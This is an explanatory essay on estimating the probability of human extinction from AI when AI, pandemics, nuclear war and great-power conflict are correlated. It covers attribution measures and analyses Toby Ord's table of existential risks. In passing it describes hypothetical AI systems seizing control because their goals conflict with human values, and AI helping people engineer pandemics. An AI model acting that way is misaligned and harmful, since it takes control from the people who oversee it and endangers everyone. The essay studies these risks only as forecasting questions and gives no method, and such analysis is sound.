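# Estimating the Probability of Human Extinction from AI When Other Catastrophic Risks Are Correlated

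## What is being estimated, and how the risks are connected

Existential risks are events that could kill every human or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Researchers, forecasters and the heads of technology companies have estimated the probability of such outcomes from nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI). These hazards are often connected. AI could help somebody design a pathogen, and a race between states to build powerful AI could end in a war. But readers usually see the probabilities as a list with one figure for each hazard, which can make the hazards seem separate. If someone says that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, the figure alone doesn't make clear whether it includes a pandemic made with AI's help or a nuclear war that an AI race started.

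McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported one such estimate in September 2026, with a time limit of a decade. The researcher was Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported his estimate with the qualification that current risks are low and the 10% applies to a future without proper safeguards. If the qualification is included, the overall chance also depends on how likely that future is; otherwise, 10% is the overall chance. The phrase "all humans" specifies the outcome but not which causes count as AI.

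Sources differ on that point. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) describes experts as worried about two broad paths, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. On that account, the 10% includes the AI-assisted pandemic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates AI-driven risk, where a system's own decisions do much of the damage, from AI-enabled risk, where a person has the harmful aim and AI adds to what that person can do. It also has a "sociotechnical" category for harm that arises from the way people, institutions and machines interact. A war over AI would probably fall there, though the paper warns that the categories overlap. A forecaster who considers only AI-driven risk would leave out both the pandemic and the war, and could give a much lower figure than a colleague with identical beliefs about the world.

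People informally call such a figure p(doom), meaning their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Elon Musk's figure of around 20% and the 10% to 25% given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may therefore describe different events, even though the numbers are similar. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose range is 10% to 20%, told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

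### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction is the death of all humans. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on this outcome because it is relatively concrete and because nearly everyone agrees that survival matters. But the paper leaves open whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but digital emulations of human minds carried on. Forecasting questions need a criterion that a judge could apply, and some count any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, even though a few thousand people could still be alive.

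An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the concept its standard form, and his *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) divides such catastrophes into four classes. In the first, humanity goes extinct. In the second, it survives but never reaches technological maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In the third, it reaches maturity in an irremediably flawed form, and in the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but then ruins its prospects. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples without extinction: a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns, or an oppressive regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment,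 the lasting loss of human influence over civilisation's direction, as an endpoint that could coexist with material prosperity.

Not every existential catastrophe involves human extinction. Extinction would generally be an existential catastrophe, but extinction caused by AI could be an exception. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. Greaves accordingly argues that the replacement of humans by other beings, including AI, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors had the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make humans matter. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no such successors. A forecaster who shares Greaves's view could assign a lower probability to AI-caused existential catastrophe than to AI-caused human extinction, at least if they thought permanent collapse and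 loss of control were unlikely.

A global catastrophe is a smaller event than extinction, and most forecasts define it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today means over 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute used this definition in a large 2022 tournament on such questions. According to *the extinction tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would qualify. The essay estimates that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades.

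No fixed factor converts the probability of one of these outcomes into the probability of another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median domain expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter questions, gave 9% and 1%. The experts' figure for catastrophe is about three times their figure for extinction, while the superforecasters' is nine times theirs. Extinction is less likely than catastrophe largely because the last survivors are hard to kill. People live far apart, in different circumstances, and some can adapt, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a case for extinction must explain why rescue, adaptation and biological survival would all fail, which a case for catastrophe doesn't have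 to do.

The ranking of hazards can depend on whether the outcome being estimated is catastrophe or extinction. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats a war between great powers as likely enough to worry about this century, but unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by itself. War might therefore rank near the top of a list of catastrophic risks but much lower on a list of extinction risks. Some philosophers also see a large moral difference between the two outcomes. Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing everyone would also prevent all later human history.

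### Marginal, conditional and total probability

A village school closes when snow blocks the roads or when its heating fails. Over 100 winter days, snow blocks the roads on 10 and the heating fails on 8. Both happen on 5 of those days, because cold spells bring snow and strain the old boiler. The marginal probability of a heating failure, meaning its probability across all 100 days, is 8%. The conditional probability of a heating failure given blocked roads is 5 in 10, or 50%. The total probability that the school closes, from any cause, is 13%. Adding 10% and 8% would give 18%, which counts the five days with both problems twice. How much of the 13% to attribute to snow is a separate question, because on those five days either problem alone would have closed the school.

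Claims about extinction come in the same forms. Hubinger's 10% is conditional if the qualification about safeguards is part of the estimate, and marginal if it is not. *Total existential risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective charity, uses the term for the cumulative risk of existential catastrophe. This total cannot be smaller than the marginal probability of catastrophe from any one hazard, so anyone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction within a decade must put extinction from all causes in that decade at 10% or more. When Bostrom surveyed the subject, people who had looked into it fairly typically estimated total existential risk over the century at 10% to 20%, though he added that these estimates rested heavily on subjective judgment.

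Natural hazards account for little of that total. Critch and Krueger point out that nature has changed little in the past 100 centuries, and humans have survived all of them. Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, then gives at most about a 1% chance of natural extinction in the next century. Nearly all the risk above that has to come from human activity. Connections between hazards matter so much here because nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI all depend on the same governments, laboratories and rivalries, whereas an asteroid and a supervolcano have no common cause.

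### Four ways in which hazards depend on each other

Two hazards are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. The dependence is positive if that probability rises and negative if it falls.

The school's cold spell was a common cause, a single condition that raises the risk of several hazards at once. For humanity, the standard example is war between great powers. Safe development of AI may need states and laboratories to cooperate, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that war, or even worsening relations, would make this much harder and intensify technological competition. The same war would raise the chance of a nuclear exchange, and presumably of biological weapons work. These hazards can occur together even if none of them causes another. A common cause can also be technical. If many essential services ran on the same AI model, one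 flaw in it could bring them all down at once.

In triggering, one hazard leads to the next. Sienicki and Sienicki ask analysts to distinguish failures that spread from failures with a shared source. The distinction matters in practice because a safeguard between two hazards can stop a failure from spreading but does nothing about a cause they share. AI can start a chain of hazards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI assistants could give many more people the skills to engineer a pandemic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines a longer chain, in which an AI race raises international tension and an authoritarian regime eventually uses AI for a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system.

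AI can also be the last link in a chain of catastrophes. Critch and Krueger describe a powerful AI system that people have deployed and can still control. A conflict among humans then destroys resources or the ability to coordinate, and humanity can no longer survive the system, although nothing inside it has changed. The resulting extinction could be attributed to either AI or war. The same ambiguity affects a comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted by Scribner), because a nuclear war that grew out of an AI race would count toward both risks.

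Pre-emption works in the other direction, since humanity can go extinct only once. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 20% chance of killing everyone before 2040, and AI has a 20% chance of doing so afterwards if anyone is left. Humanity survives the pathogen in only 80% of futures, so the probability that AI causes extinction is 16%. Without the pathogen, it would be 20%, even though the AI is no more dangerous. An estimate of AI risk therefore depends on how dangerous the forecaster thinks everything else is in the meantime, which is easy to miss when a table lists the estimate by itself.

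In one calculation, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes that human extinction and transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) pre-empt each other. If humans are extinct, nobody can build transformative AI, and once it exists, extinction is no longer possible. The paper takes the superforecasters' 0.9% chance of extinction by 2100 from causes other than engineered pandemics and adds 2.75% for transformative AI, for a total of 3.65%. Adding the two is correct only because the outcomes exclude each other. The first half of the assumption is hard to dispute. The second half is convenient in a paper about the returns to science but unsuitable for estimating AI risk, because it excludes the case in which AI arrives and then kills everyone.

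A technology can also reduce risks from other sources. One reason Critch and Krueger give for taking AI safety seriously is that safe AI could automate many preventive measures against other catastrophes. They also mention automated medical research as a possible benefit of AI, and such research might make a pandemic less dangerous by producing a vaccine months sooner. The dependence here is negative because the better AI turns out, the less likely a pandemic is to become a catastrophe.

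Common causes and triggers usually produce positive dependence, while pre-emption and protection produce negative dependence. The same pair of hazards can be linked in both ways. AI may help one person make a pathogen and another make the cure, and a sufficiently deadly pandemic would interrupt AI development. War between great powers could speed up an AI race or destroy chip factories. Which link is stronger is an empirical question for each pair, and a forecaster who raises every probability because "everything is connected" has not answered it.

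Evidence can also make two risks negatively dependent. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller considers unfriendly artificial general intelligence together with the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops civilisations from spreading through space and so would explain why astronomers see none. A hostile AI that outlived its makers would probably spread through space itself, so it would not explain this absence well. Miller models a case in which humanity faces at most one of the two dangers, and finds that convincing evidence for both may justify more optimism than convincing evidence for one alone, because evidence for each danger weakens the case for the other.

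### Correlated hazards and correlated judgments

All of these links are between events, but estimates can also be correlated, and people often confuse the two. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapon use. This finding describes how forecasters differ. It does not show that a pandemic would make an AI catastrophe more likely, or that the forecasters thought it would. A forecaster could rate every hazard at 10% and believe they are independent, or rate each at 0.1% and believe that any one of them would set off the others.

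The pattern could have several causes. Someone who thinks governments and companies handle danger badly will give every hazard a higher probability, since each depends on their competence. One reader who commented on the institute's announcement guessed that the cause was closer to temperament, a strong general expectation that the world is or is not dangerous, and suggested personality tests to check this. General pessimism cannot be the full explanation, because it would raise estimates for all hazards evenly, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters especially about the long-run threat from AI.

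The two kinds of correlation are connected when a single forecaster is unsure how competent the world's institutions are. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that they are competent, in which case AI and pandemics each have a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that they are incompetent, in which case each has an 18% chance. Her marginal probability for each hazard is 10%. If a pandemic catastrophe then occurs, she should suspect that institutions are incompetent, and her probability for an AI catastrophe should rise to about 16%, even if the pandemic had no effect on AI. A colleague with firm views on institutions might also give 10% for each hazard but would have no reason to change the AI estimate after the pandemic. Because their marginal probabilities are the same, only a conditional question, such as how likely an AI catastrophe would be after a pandemic catastrophe,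 could distinguish the two forecasters.

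## How to measure AI's share of a shared risk

Two forecasters can agree on the marginal probability of every hazard and still disagree about total risk, because the total also depends on how often the hazards coincide. They can disagree even more about "AI's share" of that risk, because the term is used for several calculations that can give very different answers. In a hypothetical example, AI and an engineered pandemic could each cause extinction this century, and a war between great powers would make both more likely.

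### From single risks to the total

Let A be the event that AI would be enough to cause extinction, and B the event that a pandemic would be. In some futures both would be enough. The total risk is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where P(A and B) is the overlap, the counterpart of the school's days with both blocked roads and no heating.

In the example, the chance of a great-power conflict is 20%. The conflict never causes extinction by itself, but it raises from 5% to 20% the chance that AI would be enough to cause extinction, and from 1% to 10% the chance that a pandemic would be. The two hazards are independent among futures with a conflict and among futures without one, so within each group the chance that both would be enough is the product of their separate probabilities.

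| | With conflict (20% of futures) | Without conflict (80%) | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would be enough | 20% | 5% | 8% |
| A pandemic would be enough | 10% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Both would be enough | 2% | 0.05% | 0.44% |
| At least one would be enough | 28% | 5.95% | 10.36% |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. AI's marginal probability, for instance, is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%.

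The two marginals alone, 8% and 2.8%, do not determine the total risk, but they do limit it. The total is smallest, at 8%, if AI would also be sufficient in every future with a sufficient pandemic, because the pandemic then adds nothing. It is largest, at 10.8%, if the two never coincide. Miller's pair of dangers would be at this upper limit, since humanity faces at most one of them. For any number of hazards, total risk lies between the largest single marginal and the sum of all the marginals, capped at 100%.

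If the probability of each hazard is held fixed, positive correlation between them lowers the total probability of extinction. Suppose that in 10,000 futures, AI would be enough to cause extinction in 800 and a pandemic in 280. If the hazards were independent, both would be enough in about 22 futures, and 1,058 would end in extinction. The correlation created by the conflict roughly doubles the overlap to 44, which reduces the number of extinctions to 1,036. The total falls because the same 800 and 280 cases overlap more, leaving more futures in which neither hazard causes extinction.

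The conflict in the example still increases the total risk, which would be 5.95% without it, because it raises both marginals. A forecaster who had considered each hazard only in peacetime, and then noticed that a war would make both worse, should raise both estimates. The larger overlap reduces the total by far less than those increases add to it. The overlap between two hazards cannot exceed the smaller marginal, so when one hazard is much larger than the rest, adding up the risks gives a fair approximation of the total, though dividing that total among the hazards is harder.

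### The share given extinction

The share given extinction is the probability that AI was the cause, given that extinction happened. If AI counts as the cause whenever it would have been enough to cause extinction, its share is P(A) / P(A or B), which is 8 / 10.36, or 77%. The same calculation gives the pandemic 27%. The two shares add up to 104% because the 44 overlapping futures are counted for both hazards.

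Listing those futures separately brings the sum back to 100%, with 73% for AI alone, 23% for the pandemic alone and 4% for futures in which either would have been enough. In epidemiology, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* similarly assigns weights that add up to 100% to classes of "causal pies", which are sets of factors that are together sufficient for a disease.

One hazard would strike first in each of the overlapping futures. AI would be the actual cause of 73% of extinctions if the pandemic always came first, and of 77% if AI always did. The gap is small here but grows with the overlap. Forecasting questions that ask what share of catastrophes AI would cause need a rule for counting these overlapping futures.

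AI's share of the risk can also be high when the danger is low. With a conflict, AI's share given extinction is 20 / 28, or 71%. Without one it is 84%, even though AI is then only a quarter as dangerous, because the risk from a pandemic falls even more steeply. Epidemiologists know this pattern well. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, give the example of phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that causes severe mental disability only when the diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. The share of disability due to the gene would approach zero in a population with a suitable diet, so biology alone doesn't determine it. AI's share of extinction risk likewise depends on the political situation.

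### The but-for contribution

AI's but-for contribution is how much total risk would fall if AI's harmful effects disappeared and all else stayed the same. In the example so far, total risk would fall from 10.36% to the pandemic's 2.8%, so AI contributes 7.56 percentage points.

Now suppose that some pathogens are too hard to make without AI's help, and that these account for 1.8 of the pandemic's 2.8 points. Total risk is still 10.36%, but removing AI would now also prevent those pandemics, leaving a risk of only 1%. AI's but-for contribution rises to 9.36 points, or 90% of the total. A forecaster who counts AI-assisted pandemics only as pandemics would still put AI's share given extinction at 77%.

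Removing the pandemic would cut the risk by 2.36 points (23%). Removing the conflict would cut it by 4.41 points (43%), even though the conflict never causes extinction directly. The philosopher Toby Ord, reasoning in a similar way, estimated that great-power war contributes about a tenth of this century's existential risk. The contributions of AI, the pandemic and the conflict add up to 156%.

Such sums are normal in epidemiology. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) defines the attributable fraction as the average risk of disease in a population minus the average risk among people without some exposure, divided by the population's average risk. Levine notes that fractions calculated separately for different exposures usually add up to more than 100%, because removing any one of several necessary factors would have prevented the same case.

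Smoking and asbestos are the textbook example of two risk factors for one outcome. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use lung cancer rates that Hilt and colleagues published in 1986. For every 10,000 people in each group, lung cancer developed in 12 with neither exposure, 95 with smoking alone, 67 with asbestos alone and 451 with both. If the exposures caused these differences, then among 10,000 people with both, removing smoking would prevent 384 of the 451 cancers (85%), and removing asbestos would prevent 356 (79%). These fractions add up to 164% because they both count the cancers that needed both exposures, which removing either one would have prevented. Luo and colleagues calculate that these make up between 67% and 79% of the cancers in this group.

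Futures in which both hazards are necessary raise the sum of but-for contributions above 100%, because they count toward both hazards. Futures in which either hazard is sufficient lower the sum below 100%, because removing one hazard leaves the other to do the same damage. In the original version of the example, where AI doesn't help with pathogens, AI contributes 73% and the pandemic 23%, and the remaining 4% is futures in which either would have been sufficient. If some pandemics need AI's help, the two contributions add up to 113%.

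AI's share also depends on how broadly the hazard is defined. Levine points out that broadening the definition of an exposure raises its attributable fraction, provided that the people added have a higher risk than those still excluded. In her extreme example, treating being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer gives an attributable fraction of 100% but explains nothing. Similarly, a forecaster could raise AI's share by counting every pandemic whose makers used AI at some stage, but removing AI would not prevent the pandemics whose makers would have managed without it.

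### Causes that only bring the date forward

Greenland and Robins distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without an exposure, from etiologic cases, which include every case the exposure helped cause. AI's but-for contribution corresponds to the excess cases, while its share given extinction is closer to the etiologic cases because it concerns what actually caused the outcome.

They illustrate the difference with 24 leukaemia cases over 20 years in a group exposed to radiation, when 18 would have been expected anyway. The radiation may have caused six cases and played no part in the other 18. Or it may have made every case occur five years early, so that six cases that would have occurred after the 20-year period fell within it. The excess fraction is 25% either way, but the radiation had a causal role in a quarter of the cases on the first account and in all of them on the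 second. Only knowledge of the biology could show which account is right, because both give the same number of cases.

Greenland and Robins describe a soldier whom a machine gun kills ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The machine gun clearly killed him, but for a public health planner who only counts deaths by the end of the day, it may have made no difference. Similarly, if an AI system killed everyone in 2060 and a pathogen would have done so in 2070, AI would be the cause of extinction but would add nothing to the risk of extinction by 2100.

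A but-for figure therefore needs a deadline. Greenland and Robins note that rabies killed practically every American born in 1860 who developed it, but they would all have died within 120 years of infection anyway, so the excess fraction over that period is zero. Similarly, if humanity will die out eventually, every hazard's but-for contribution shrinks toward zero as the deadline moves later. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the effect on timing directly, for example in years of life lost. For extinction, the equivalent would be the expected years of human history lost.

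### The net contribution

AI may also prevent disasters, in which case removing AI entirely would reduce the total risk by less than removing only its harmful effects. Suppose AI speeds up vaccines and the detection of outbreaks, which lowers the risk from pandemics made without AI's help from 3% to 1%. A world without AI would then have a total risk of 3%, and AI's net contribution would be 10.36 − 3 = 7.36 points, or 71% of the total risk with AI.

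AI's net contribution to total risk can be negative. If pandemic risk without AI were 12%, AI would lower total risk by 1.64 percentage points, even though it would still account for most of the extinction risk in a world with AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly argues that postponing superintelligent AI would give researchers more time to make it safe, but would also leave humanity exposed for longer to synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology without the protection AI could provide. Whether delay lowers total risk then depends largely on how AI's own risk compares with the sum of the others. Making this comparison requires an estimate of the risk from everything else in a world without advanced AI, which forecasters seldom state.

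### Splitting the overlap

Shares sometimes have to add up to exactly 100%. The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's gains from cooperation among its members. To apply it here, we start from a world with no hazards, add them one at a time, and record how much each raises total risk. We then repeat this for every possible order and average each hazard's increases.

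In the original example, if AI is counted first, it adds 8 points and the pandemic then adds 2.36. If the pandemic is counted first, it adds 2.8 points and AI then adds 7.56. The averages are 7.78 points for AI (75%) and 2.58 for the pandemic (25%). Each hazard is assigned the probability of the futures in which only that hazard would have been enough to cause extinction, plus half of the 0.44-point overlap. If 1.8 points of the pandemic risk also depend on AI, the method splits those points evenly too, and AI's share rises to 84%.

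*Explaining the "Why"* (2026) sets out the four conditions behind the rule. The shares must add up to the whole, a member that never contributes anything must get nothing, and two members that contribute equally to every group must get equal shares. If the total is a sum of separate parts, dividing each part separately and adding the results must give the same shares as dividing the total. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. The last condition allows the overlap to be treated separately, and within the overlap AI and the pandemic are interchangeable, so each gets half. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same method to divide the risk of an extreme event, measured against a safe baseline, among the actions of interacting agents.

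Equal treatment is a choice about fairness, though, and others are possible. For two factors, the equal-split rule of Luo and colleagues gives the same result as a Shapley split. It assigns 52% of the responsibility for a doubly exposed worker's cancer to smoking, 46% to asbestos and the rest to background causes. Using the same data, their alternative rule, which treats workplace exposure as more blameworthy, assigns 56% to 57% to asbestos and 40% to 41% to smoking.

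Courts might not split responsibility at all. Luo and colleagues describe a British case in which the Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to workplace asbestos exposure, even though it had raised the risk of disease by only about 18%. Greenland and Robins regard dividing joint cases as a legal problem, not a scientific one.

The result also depends on which causes are on the list. Adding the conflict to AI and the pandemic in the original example lowers AI's Shapley share from 75% to 61%, with 22% for the conflict and 17% for the pandemic, even though the danger from AI has not changed. Levine cites the statistician Oscar Kempthorne's view that dividing causality into quantities is meaningless when several forces act together. This objection is reasonable for planning, because AI's Shapley contribution is 7.78 points but no available step lowers total risk by that amount. Removing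 AI would lower it by 7.56 points if the pandemic remained and by 8 if somebody had already removed the pandemic.

### What a record of first causes leaves out

All these measures except the total require some knowledge of what would have happened otherwise. Even a very long record of actual extinctions would not supply it. Imagine records from 10,000 planets like the one in the original example, showing which hazard destroyed each civilisation, and suppose AI always comes first when each hazard would be enough on its own. In these records, AI destroyed 800 civilisations, pandemics destroyed 236, and 8,964 survived.

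Without AI, pandemics would have destroyed between 236 and 1,036 worlds, because nobody knows what would have happened to the 800 that AI destroyed first. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate about 257, but the true figure in the example is 280. The same records are consistent with a but-for contribution from AI of anywhere from zero to 8 percentage points.

Tsiatis (1975) proved a general version of this result in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. In the standard model, each animal in an experiment has a potential survival time for every cause of death, meaning the age at which it would die if that cause were the only one. Researchers observe only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause. Tsiatis showed that some model with independent causes always fits the observed deaths perfectly, whatever the true relation between the causes.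 A good fit is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent.

The error can be large. In one version of Tsiatis's illustration, an animal exposed only to the first risk has a 37% chance of surviving to age 10 (in arbitrary units). The usual calculation, which assumes the risks are independent, gives 14%. This estimate is too low because one risk tends to spare the animals that the other would kill early.

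Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, found conditions under which measuring additional variables overcomes the problem for certain families of models. In the imaginary records, such a variable might be the level of tension between great powers on each planet. Humanity has no records of its own extinction, so this method can't be used for extinction itself. Researchers have to estimate the dependence between AI and other hazards by studying mechanisms, such as how much AI helps someone make a pathogen, or by asking forecasters about a world without one of the hazards. Tsiatis likewise concluded that a realistic treatment needed closer study of the biology.

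### Learning that AGI is absent and preventing it

One way to ask about such a world is to request the probability of extinction given that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost all human work. This conditional probability describes what to expect on learning that there is no AGI, which can differ from what would happen if somebody prevented it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on prediction markets, distinguishes observing an event from bringing it about. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, the probability after an intervention is P(extinction | do(no AGI)), where "do" means changing whether AGI exists without changing the things that normally influence it, such as conflict.

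The version of the example in which AI neither assists nor prevents pandemics shows the difference. Suppose that war speeds up the race to build AGI, so that AGI appears in 90% of futures with a conflict and 60% of futures without one. Then only about 6% of futures without AGI have a conflict, and the average risk of extinction from a pandemic across all futures without AGI is 1.5%. But preventing AGI would leave the chance of a conflict at 20% and the risk of extinction from a pandemic at 2.8%.

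The bias could also go the other way. If war destroys chip factories, AGI might appear in only 50% of futures with a war and 90% of the rest. Futures without AGI would then be more likely to include a war, and the risk among them would be 6%. Subtracting the risk in futures without AGI from the total risk would put AI's contribution at 8.8 percentage points in the earlier case and 4.4 in this one, but the correct figure is 7.56 in both.

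The blogger dynomight makes the same point in *Prediction market does not imply causation* about markets that estimate the probability of one event if another occurs. Their prices can be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to action. Researchers normally deal with this by assigning the condition at random, which is impossible for the arrival of AGI. Forecasters can at least state whether they are estimating a conditional probability or a causal effect.

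They should also state how the prevention would work. The formula for the attributable fraction uses the risk among unexposed people, but many readers interpret it as the effect of removing the exposure. Levine objects that this interpretation has no clear meaning until somebody names an intervention. Eliminating obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from eliminating it through liposuction. In the example, extinction risk would fall from 10.36% to 1.9% if a treaty prevented AGI and also halved the chance of a great-power conflict, but only to 10% if a war prevented AGI by destroying the chip factories.

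### Which measure suits which decision

The table below uses the version of the example in which 1.8 points of pandemic risk depend on AI. For the net contribution, it also assumes that AI's protective uses keep the remaining pandemic risk lower than it would otherwise be.

| Decision | Suitable measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether humanity's overall exposure is acceptable | Total risk | 10.36% |
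| Which cause to bet on if extinction happens | Share given extinction | 77% for AI, with AI-assisted pandemics counted as pandemics |
| How much making AI harmless could achieve, if its benefits remain | AI's but-for contribution | 9.36 points |
| Whether to stop AI development altogether | AI's net contribution, for a stated way of stopping it | 7.36 points |
| How much preventing great-power war could achieve | The conflict's but-for contribution | 4.41 points |
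| How to divide a bill between those responsible for AI and for pandemics | Shapley split, if the parties accept equal treatment | 84% for AI |

A funder also needs to know how much of each hazard the money would remove. Levine warns against ranking health priorities by attributable fraction when no intervention is available, and the same caution applies here. Suppose a research programme could eliminate a tenth of AI's but-for contribution, and a diplomatic effort at the same cost could halve the chance of a great-power conflict. The research would lower total risk by about 0.9 points and the diplomacy by 2.2, although conflict contributes less than half as much as AI.

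## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) includes a table of his estimates of the probability that each major hazard will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. Few other people have estimated the risks from so many hazards in one place, and later work has used his figures.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
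| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| *All natural risks* | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
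| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| *All human-caused risks* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |
| *Total* | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The "other" row covers permanent dystopia, nanotechnology, aliens, radical scientific experiments and microbes that spacecraft might bring back from other planets.

The figures exclude disasters from which humanity would recover, however terrible. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) explains that Ord thinks nuclear war or climate change could kill billions of people, and that such an outcome is probably far more likely than the 1 in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe in his table.

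Ord bases his estimates of the natural risks on humanity's record of survival, as Critch and Krueger do, but he counts all of the roughly 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed, as he explains in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about 2 in a billion. There is no such record for engineered pathogens. Ord rates engineered pandemics over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, while a weapons programme or a cult might be trying to kill everyone.

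### What the AI figure includes

Ord's 10% for AI is the product of two estimates. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there was about a 50% chance that someone would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and then a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future. The 20% is conditional on such AI being created, and it covers loss of control, which people could survive. A reader who accepts the 20% but now thinks such AI is almost certain to arrive this century would put the risk of losing control near 20%.

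Ord also expects humanity to take these risks more seriously as they grow, and he writes that the table's estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares that case to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, or about 1 in 3. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes the 10% as conditional on significant investment in safety, but it is closer to a marginal probability, because Ord gave his best guess after weighing how people were likely to respond. Hubinger's 10% has almost the opposite condition, because of its qualification about safeguards.

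It is less clear which AI catastrophes the row covers. Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control because its goals conflict with human values. He also mentions a slow transfer of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems, but he doesn't say whether the 10% includes them. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent could belong under "unaligned AI" or under "other". AI-assisted pandemics seem to belong with pandemics, since Ord's 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, treats language models that help bioterrorists as part of pandemic risk. If they are counted there, the AI row is smaller than the total risk that would not exist without AI, because that total also includes pandemics that only AI made possible.

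### Adding up the rows

The rows add up to 19.0% if the natural hazards enter once, through their subtotal. This would be the total risk if the hazards never coincided. If the hazards were independent, humanity would have to survive each in turn, and the total would be

1 − (0.9 × 0.967² × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999²) = 17.8%.

At the other extreme, if every smaller hazard were sufficient to cause an existential catastrophe only in futures where AI was also sufficient, the total risk would be AI's 10%. Ord's own total is 1 in 6, or about 16.7%.

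Ord's figures are too coarse to show whether he assumed a positive correlation between the risks. Taken literally, his total of 16.7% removes 2.3 percentage points of double counting, about twice the 1.1 points that independence would remove. But independence would give a total of 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which also rounds to 1 in 6. And if Ord's unrounded figure for AI were 9% instead of 10%, independence would give 16.9%, almost the same as his total. The table is therefore consistent with independence or a moderate positive correlation. Complete nesting would fit only if Ord's unrounded figure for AI were well above 10%.

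If Ord's stated total risk is right, AI would be enough on its own to cause the catastrophe in 60% of the cases where an existential catastrophe occurs. That share could be as low as 53% if no two hazards ever occurred together.

### Correlation and the value of removing a risk

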